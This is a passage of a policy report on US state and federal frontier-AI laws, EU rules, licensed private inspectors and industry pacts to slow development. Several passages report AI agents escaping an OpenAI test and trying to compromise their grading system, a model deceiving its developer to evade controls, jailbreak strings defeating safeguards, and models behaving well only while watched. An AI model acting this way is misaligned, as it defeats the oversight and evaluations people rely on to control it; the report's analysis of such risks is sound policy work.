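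These are outside estimates, and Kaplan says such estimates have usually been too high for Anthropic's models. The laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so they could cover a model whose first training run fell short. But if the estimates are roughly right, the laws miss many of the models they were written for.

Once a company has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer, even if its later models are smaller. If its revenue is also high enough, it must have a framework. But the framework, the published risk assessments and the incident reports apply only to models above that threshold. The company can therefore release a model below it without publishing anything under these laws, even if that model is its newest and most capable. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models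 but doesn't require it. Its whistleblower protections cover warnings about any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, whatever its size.

Better training methods will make the gap wider. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year would take about 0.67 × 10^26 next year. The laws would then cover the first model to have it but not later models that reach it with less compute.

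California expected to have to revise the definition, and its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to do so. The legislature would then have to make any change. Michigan's pending bill uses spending thresholds instead, covering a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent at least $100 million on models in the past year. A simpler fix would be to keep the revenue test and apply the duties to every advanced model a qualifying company releases. This would still miss a small company with a dangerous model, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

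### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Developers of models at or above that threshold must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 included a weaker power, which would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, but lawmakers removed it.

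The act describes these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Companies that follow the code have outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health, rights or property. The code also covers dangers that the American laws don't, such as large-scale manipulation.

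CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law, but it doesn't think the states copied Europe. The compute threshold in most state bills comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and many researchers, companies and campaigners worked on both the American and European rules. The state laws add less than they seem to for a company that already follows the European code, though they do make more of its information public.

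### The first year of SB 53

There is very little public evidence of what SB 53 has achieved. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before it passed, as the law's text acknowledges, so SB 53 is not the reason those frameworks exist. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effect. Around then, California had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents, and developers had to use contact details on a website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

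Since then, the law's confidentiality rules have made outside assessment difficult. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must begin publishing yearly summaries in January 2027, but these will be anonymous and combine all incidents. No enforcement action has been widely reported, though the attorney general could be investigating privately.

The OpenAI hack of the technology company Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that SB 53 requires too few reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes how the incident prompted several bills in Congress. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk coming true. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count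 without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hack caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to tell California about it. If the model was below the compute threshold, OpenAI certainly had none. Reports of accidents like this could warn officials of something worse, but lawmakers probably lost that warning when they narrowed the definition to incidents that cause harm.

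A fairer test of the law is whether developers now manage risk better. CSIS cites two sets of ratings from before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The rating organisation SaferAI scored the best company's risk management at 34 percent. A marked improvement in these ratings among companies covered by SB 53 would be some evidence that disclosure works, although rising public alarm could also have caused it.

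### Why modest bills pass

CSIS compared the state bills and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. The shutdown requirement was dropped first, then the ban on risky releases and, outside Illinois, the compulsory audit.

CSIS reads this mostly as a success. States have tried out ideas, dropped those with little support and settled on measures that governments and companies accept. California passed a mild law that became the standard, and New York and a pending bill in Massachusetts moved towards it. In CSIS's view, this shared minimum gives Congress something to build on, and states can tighten the rules later, as Illinois did with audits.

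The same record could also mean that state laws will mostly require what companies already do, if bills pass only after legislators remove whatever the industry opposes. Such laws would be least effective where a company's interests conflict with the public's, as in the decision to delay a profitable release. CSIS itself calls the agreed measures a "minimum common denominator". Wiener replied in February that opposition from OpenAI and others showed SB 53 was "actually doing something", but this is weak evidence because companies also oppose rules that are merely inconvenient.

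Events since June favour the first reading somewhat. Illinois enacted its audit requirement despite the failures elsewhere. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, including SB 813, and then ordered a group of experts to recommend stronger rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order raises the possibility of a government-verified "kill switch", an idea that had helped to defeat SB 1047. In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. But politicians probably changed their minds because of Mythos and the Hugging Face hack, and there is little sign that any company's disclosures persuaded them. The states may have done something useful by having good legislation ready for a moment of alarm, but the theory was that disclosure itself would create the pressure.

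### The fight over preemption

Congress can end state regulation of AI by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. It nearly did so in 2025, when a large budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Congress eventually dropped the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino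 and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that "an executive order can't block states". By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress pass light national rules that would override existing and future state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a partly similar draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

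Critics argue that following fifty sets of state rules would waste companies' effort and make the United States fall behind China, but this argument is weak against these three laws. The concern is reasonable in general, because states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects. These three, however, share definitions, thresholds and a list of ten topics for the framework, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, meets the deadlines in all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that developers must still plan for different agencies, audits and whistleblower rules, but calls the laws a "de facto national compliance standard". Companies with revenue above $500 million can afford to plan for these differences. The laws also let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal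 standard, if the state approves one.

A better objection is that voters in other states did not elect the California legislature. Supporters of state regulation cannot easily dismiss this, because their theory depends on a few states setting rules for everyone. The objection matters little when a law only requires developers to publish a document, but it would matter much more if one state required a shutdown system that changed the product nationwide, or if two states made demands that no single model could meet.

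Preemption doesn't have to weaken the rules, either. The June draft would have required audits every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires, and set much larger penalties than any state's. But the audits and the main limits on the states would have expired after three years. Until then, no state could have tightened its own rules on development. States could accept these terms if they trusted Congress to keep up with the technology.

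### The federal bills of late 2026

The politics had changed by December, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, which state officials have no power to do today.

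- The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive. Licensed private organisations would examine developers, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. According to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original, has not signed on.
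- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It too relies on private organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues consider that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, including use by the company's own staff. The regulator could limit how fast a model's abilities or the resources behind it grow, and could require human oversight, which in effect would allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

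Anthropic has offered lawmakers a less demanding template, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. It calls for published safety frameworks and risk assessments, so it would add little to what the three states already require. CSIS was surprised that the framework left out security measures to prevent model theft, which every other set of rules in CSIS's comparison included. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had revived another AI safety bill by September, but WLRN listed it as not yet formally introduced.

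Any of the three main bills would do much more than the state laws, so the states' influence on them is hard to measure. The June draft clearly copied the states' framework, definition of catastrophic risk and $500 million revenue test. The power to block a model came from elsewhere, since the states that considered banning risky releases rejected the idea. None of the bills has passed, and the new Congress does not meet until January. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

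The White House can move faster than either Congress or the states. Its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. The federal government also has tools that states lack. In June 2026 it used export controls to block non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models, and its testing centre has agreements with five leading developers to examine models before release. But a president's order can be withdrawn by the same president or the next, whereas a state law stays in force until the legislature repeals it or Congress overrides it.

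### What the case for state laws assumes

State regulation relies on developers following a few states' rules across the country, which US developers will probably do. They are unlikely to give up customers in three of the largest states to avoid publishing a document, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California. Foreign developers are less likely to comply. A Chinese company whose model Americans download for free, for example, may have no office or assets that a state could reach.

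The laws must also cover the models that could cause a catastrophe, and they may now miss most of the newest ones. This is the most serious weakness but also the easiest to fix, because California's review of the definition of covered models is due within weeks. The laws address misuse and loss of control, but not war or a national government's lawful use of AI to entrench its own power.

Disclosure also has to lead to action. This is more plausible with a state regulator than with market pressure, because the regulator can read confidential reports that customers never see. But the attorney general can only look for a broken rule and seek a small fine, or pass a troubling report to someone with more power. If no such person acts, a developer can disclose a serious danger accurately and on time, face no penalty, and still release the model.

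Finally, Congress has to build on the state laws before they become irrelevant. It looks less likely to override them than it did a year ago. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Even so, the first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028, and the state's first public report on incidents is due by January 2029. If an 18-month takeoff of the kind Gan describes began now, it would be over by the middle of 2028.

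## Can private inspectors under public licence keep up with AI?

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer keeps its promises, but nobody in the state has to decide whether those promises are good enough. Some people want governments to make that decision and leave the inspecting to private specialists, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Governments would approve these organizations to test or audit AI systems against set standards. Supporters hope IVOs would have the skills and money that regulators lack, and would be accountable to the public in a way that companies' own safety teams are not.

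### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in ordinary regulation. The "technical deficit" is that legislators and officials cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Governments therefore tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies. This creates a "democratic deficit", because company engineers then make choices that belong to the public. Democratic control mattered little when a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, since everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People disagree much more about what counts as a biased AI system, yet the International Organization for Standardization has published a technical document on the subject. The public also cannot read such documents freely. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI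 standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

They first outlined their remedy in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or a general principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. It requires every AI company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose which one, and can switch.
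4. It keeps checking the results, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because one that missed the government's target would lose its licence. Competition should push them to invent better and cheaper ways to check AI, which Hadfield and Clark consider the main benefit. Companies invest billions in making AI more capable but very little in tools for checking it, and government engineers have little incentive to build those tools.

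Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack its models and find their weaknesses. At first the standard would be a principle requiring tests that justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks could not make the model more useful to terrorists seeking biological toxins. An expert panel would decide which companies' methods met that standard and add precise measures as it learned more.

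An inspector could hold licences in several countries, each of which would set its own target. The United States and China would not have to agree on technical standards, and a developer could use one inspector to enter several markets. Clark has a stake in the design because he co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

### Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps competing inspectors but lets developers opt in. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from victims' lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Victims could still sue if a developer's model escaped from a test and attacked someone. A developer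 that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection.

Ball compares AI with the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. But phone companies are also heavily regulated, as Ball acknowledges, and similar protection for AI companies would weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million.

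Ball opposes a central regulator partly for political reasons. The companies it oversees would know more than the regulator and could gradually shape its rules. Lawyers, doctors and teachers, whose work AI threatens, could also lobby it to slow AI down, for instance by having it require a licensed human to review a model's output. With several inspectors, a developer can leave one whose rules have become needlessly complicated.

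The other reasons for using private inspectors are practical. Ball expects inspectors to need advanced AI themselves, and government agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress also underfunds technical agencies, even when both parties support their work. Ball gives the example of outdated computer systems at the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Developers may also be more willing to share sensitive information with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use it against them.

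These worries are reasonable, but a licensing commission would face many of the same problems. It would also need money and experts, and lobbyists could press it to approve a lenient inspector. Ball tries to limit political interference by denying the commission broad power to make rules. Governments may find hiring easier than people assume, since Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able staff.

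### How California's SB 813 lost its immunity

Fathom, which promotes licensed inspectors and had Ball as a fellow, sponsored a California bill based on similar ideas. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March 2025 text, notes that Fathom hoped to become one of the approved inspectors.

Under that text, the state's attorney general had to approve at least one private certifier. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, certification was a complete defence to a lawsuit unless the defendant had committed intentional misconduct. This protection went well beyond Ball's plan, because it covered more than misuse and protected grossly negligent companies. The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for driverless cars, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian,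 the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

Consumer lawyers objected to the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, but its complaints were that the criteria were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. Lawmakers then removed the immunity over successive versions of the bill, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows.

| Version | Who approves inspectors | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
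|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | No special effect |
| Law signed on 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but does not decide the case |

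GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which grants no immunity. If an AI system harms someone, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. California's Government Operations Agency approves IVOs and has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approval and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The law expressly allows companies to develop and operate AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit.

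California has adopted only two of Hadfield and Clark's four steps, licensing inspectors and being able to withdraw their licences. The state sets no safety target for models and doesn't require anyone to buy an inspection. A June 2026 version of the bill would have required a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law mostly sets requirements for the inspectors. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers, to have evidence in court that it took care, or to meet an audit requirement such as the one in Illinois.

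The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

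Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### Virginia and Congress

Virginia has passed a law to study the idea. Ohio has an IVO bill and Connecticut has a pilot programme, according to an industry letter in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The industry group that wrote the letter fears that states will develop incompatible standards.

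The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act came much closer to a regulatory market. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed IVOs, set conflict-of-interest rules for them and disciplined any that broke those rules. Large frontier developers would have had to hire IVOs for the draft's twice-yearly audits and give them access to staff and unredacted documents. The center could have referred problems to the US attorney general.

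These IVOs would also have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require its auditors to do. But the standards the center was to write for developers were voluntary, so two IVOs could have disagreed about what was adequate. Representative Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not fix this.

### Why inspectors might be lenient

A developer that pays for its own inspection has a reason to choose a lenient inspector. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813 could create a "race to the bottom", with certifiers lowering their standards to attract clients. If a strict inspector requires the $50 million precaution from earlier sections and a lenient one does not, the lenient inspector could charge $40 million more and still save the developer $10 million.

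Something similar happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. These private companies rated bonds by the risk that borrowers would not repay, and many investors and regulators relied on the ratings. The banks that created mortgage bonds paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that collapsed when American house prices fell. Hadfield and Clark stress that the agencies were also shielded from liability for mistaken ratings, and that no government body formally oversaw them.

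Under the scheme, the government would add the missing oversight by checking what each inspector achieved, and it could revoke an inspector's licence. Five or ten inspectors are easier to watch than a thousand AI companies. Inspectors would also have a reason to report a competitor who cheated.

Ball would penalise the lenient inspector's customers as well. If the commission revoked an inspector's licence, every developer the inspector had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid an inspector known for leniency.

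This threat works only if revocation is likely. The earlier company, with $30 billion in assets and a 0.3 percent chance of disaster, faced an expected loss of $90 million from lawsuits. If the disaster would come from misuse, Ball's protection is worth that much to the company. If both inspectors charge the same, choosing the lenient one saves the company $50 million, so the choice pays off unless the chance of losing the protection is above 50/90, or about 56 percent. That chance would have to be higher still if the company could quickly get a certificate from someone else. A commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that exposed several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

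California's laws also restrict inspectors' fees and job moves. Under SB 813, an IVO may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. This prevents a company from paying for a favourable result, but a strict IVO can still lose next year's contract. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also banned such jobs for a year after the audit, but the official summary of the final law does not mention that ban.

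Pooled funding would address the conflict more directly. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government grants or a common fund, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. If whoever ran the fund also assigned the inspectors, developers could not choose a lenient one. This would weaken the competition that is supposed to make inspectors improve, but that may be worth accepting, since the nuclear insurance pool seems to have inspected plants well without competitors.

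### Spotting a lenient inspector

All these safeguards require someone to notice that an inspector is lenient. For driverless cars, a government can count crashes, but it cannot judge inspectors by counting catastrophes. Suppose a strict inspector's client has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a lenient inspector's client has a 0.3 percent chance. Their chances of getting through ten years without one are

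0.998^10 = 98 percent and 0.997^10 = 97 percent

After a decade, both inspectors would probably have perfect records, even though one client's risk had been 50% higher than the other's.

The government would therefore have to judge the inspectors' methods, which takes expertise it is already short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need to hire more technical staff and fund its oversight properly. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had far too little money to check the work. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI.

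### Are there tests worth certifying against?

China has shown that a government can write precise tests for AI. Its technical standard for chatbots requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first bank and no more than 5 percent of the second, which an inspector could easily check.

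Such a test is better at showing how a model treats ordinary users than how it withstands a determined attacker. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests, and each rewording of a request has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 20 versions has a

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but a pass mark that sounds strict can still leave a large gap.

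Red-teaming is closer to what an attacker would do. It can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because another team or method might find one. Researchers have found strings of apparently meaningless characters that get around a model's safeguards, and a tester who never tried them could have passed a vulnerable model. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly recognise tests, so a model might behave well only while the inspector is watching.

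Business groups that opposed AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, professional rules and resources. They had an interest in saying so, but some supporters of the California bills agreed there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. Bogen, who welcomed the laws, also said safety audits work best against a defined standard.

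Inspectors can already find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it protects its models from theft, and whether managers ignored a warning before a release. AB 1405 mainly covers checks of this kind on a company's internal controls. Such checks can justify saying that a company follows its procedures, but not that its latest model is safe, and customers could easily confuse the two.

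Hadfield and Clark expect better tests once developers have to pay for them. That is plausible, because guaranteed customers would attract investors and skilled staff, but the market would be small. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on inspections, the total would be $200 million, or 0.05% of the $400 billion projected to be spent each year on AI infrastructure. Inspectors don't need budgets as large as the developers', but they would have to test models that developers keep using those budgets to improve.

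### What the case for licensed inspectors assumes

Private inspection depends on developers being required to buy inspections or having a strong reason to want them. California provides little of either. Illinois's audit duty and the White House's December deadline for hiring auditors are beginning to meet this condition for the largest American companies, but it is met much less well for foreign developers that release open-weight models.

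Private inspection also needs enough developers to support several inspectors. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition between inspectors will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. With only a few frontier developers, an inspector might have just one or two clients and be unable to afford losing one.

Governments must be able to recognise a poor inspector and be willing to remove it. This is realistic when accidents are common enough to count. It is the weakest assumption for catastrophes, because an inspector's record provides little evidence of its quality and experts do not yet agree on which tests show that a model is safe.

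Inspectors have to keep up with AI, and their findings have to change what developers do. Private bodies can probably revise a test faster than a legislature can revise a law, but California's criteria for approving IVOs are not due until 2028, and its register of auditors not until 2029. Inspection could reduce misuse and loss of control, but it would do little to prevent war or a government's abuse of its own AI. Even for misuse, an IVO that finds a model dangerous can only warn the developer, because SB 813 gives neither the IVO nor the state any power to stop the release.

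## Can AI companies agree among themselves to slow down?

A developer can voluntarily hold back a dangerous model, but it may decide against it because competitors would use the time to catch up or pull ahead. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence" and that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

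In a coordination pact, AI companies agree to limit or slow development together. A company that waits keeps its place in the market if its rivals wait too, and all of them get more time for safety work.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals that can each deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the cognitive work that people do. The paper has the United States and China mainly in mind, but the reasoning also fits two companies. If the system is safe, the first to deploy it wins a prize worth V, and the other gets a share S of that prize. If it is unsafe, both suffer a loss D, including the one that waited. Let π be the chance that the system is safe and I the cost of deploying it. The expected results are

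First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each rival $10 trillion, and the winner takes the whole prize of $1 trillion. The first to deploy can then expect

0.9 × $1 trillion − 0.1 × $10 trillion − $0.1 trillion = −$200 billion

while the other can expect to lose $1 trillion. Neither would deploy if it had no rival. But a company that believes its rival is about to deploy does $800 billion better by going first. The expected cost of disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison, and a bigger disaster would not make either of them more hesitant.

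With these numbers, a company would rather be first than second whenever the prize is worth more than $111 billion, but it breaks even only if the prize is worth more than $1.22 trillion. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster would cost each rival $20 trillion, the lower limit stays at $111 billion and the upper limit rises to $2.33 trillion.

The race gets worse if a company thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. If a developer thinks its own system has a 92 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90 percent chance, going first is worth an extra $200 billion to it (0.02 × $10 trillion). The paper calls this extra value the "saviour premium" and finds the attitude behind it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

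According to the paper, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. This seems too pessimistic when the prize is $1 trillion. If neither company deploys, each gets zero, which is better than losing $200 billion, so a company that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to cheat. The paper itself finds that reliable monitoring could reduce racing while the rivals are still far from deployment.

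Trust alone cannot hold an agreement together once the prize is large enough. If the prize is $2 trillion, the first company to deploy can expect to gain $700 billion, while the other can expect to lose $1 trillion. Each would break the agreement if it could, although this would leave the two companies $300 billion worse off in total. Monitoring may even make the end of the race more dangerous, because a company that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

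### Liability and a shared prize

Liability raises the cost of going first. In the paper's version, a developer deposits money before deployment and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that each rival would suffer, or $20 trillion in the example, which nobody could pay. A deposit of $500 billion would raise the region's lower edge only from $111 billion to $167 billion. It would also not change the main reason for racing. If losing the race means losing all influence over what follows, a company may be willing to forfeit $500 billion to win.

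The alternative is to make losing less bad. Under a "windfall clause", the winner promises in advance to share extraordinary profits. If the loser gets 30 percent, the lower edge of the region rises to $278 billion, but the upper edge also rises, to $1.75 trillion, because the winner keeps less. The region is therefore wider in dollars than before. It closes only when the loser's share reaches about 48 percent, so a promise to share a token amount would achieve little.

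Several AI developers earn large revenues today, so the market is not yet winner-takes-all. But the outcome in the model depends on what the competitors expect. President Trump told company leaders in September that in superintelligence "you're probably not going to have a second place", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

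At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

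The companies promised to stop in dangerous circumstances, but each chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to check for breaches or punish them. The promise to publish frameworks worked fairly well. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs around the Paris deadline, and California has since made publication compulsory for the largest developers. The promise to stop has fared worse. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Zhu found that other developers have weakened their frameworks too.

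### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

The next attempt followed the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test, hundreds of which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the system grading them. That month senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

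On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

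Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not prevent escapes during internal tests, such as the July agents' escape.

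Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are large. Signatories of the voluntary White House accord of 29 September agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord didn't ask for a halt either. The head of Microsoft attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

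### Did anyone change their plans?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, though no joint agreement required it. After the July escape, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and stopped work on its next Astra model. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. These pauses are evidence against the paper's prediction that "warning shots" will not slow a race, but they were short, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

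Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it needs the time to improve security and alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to develop more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

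Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The delay had already appeared in October as a risk factor in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. The article concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Some of its research also continued. Anthropic's own charts include an unreleased model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

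Even so, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So companies can slow down a little alone, but Anthropic would probably lose its position if it delayed longer, unless Google and OpenAI joined in.

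### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to hold back a product look a lot like a cartel. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own.

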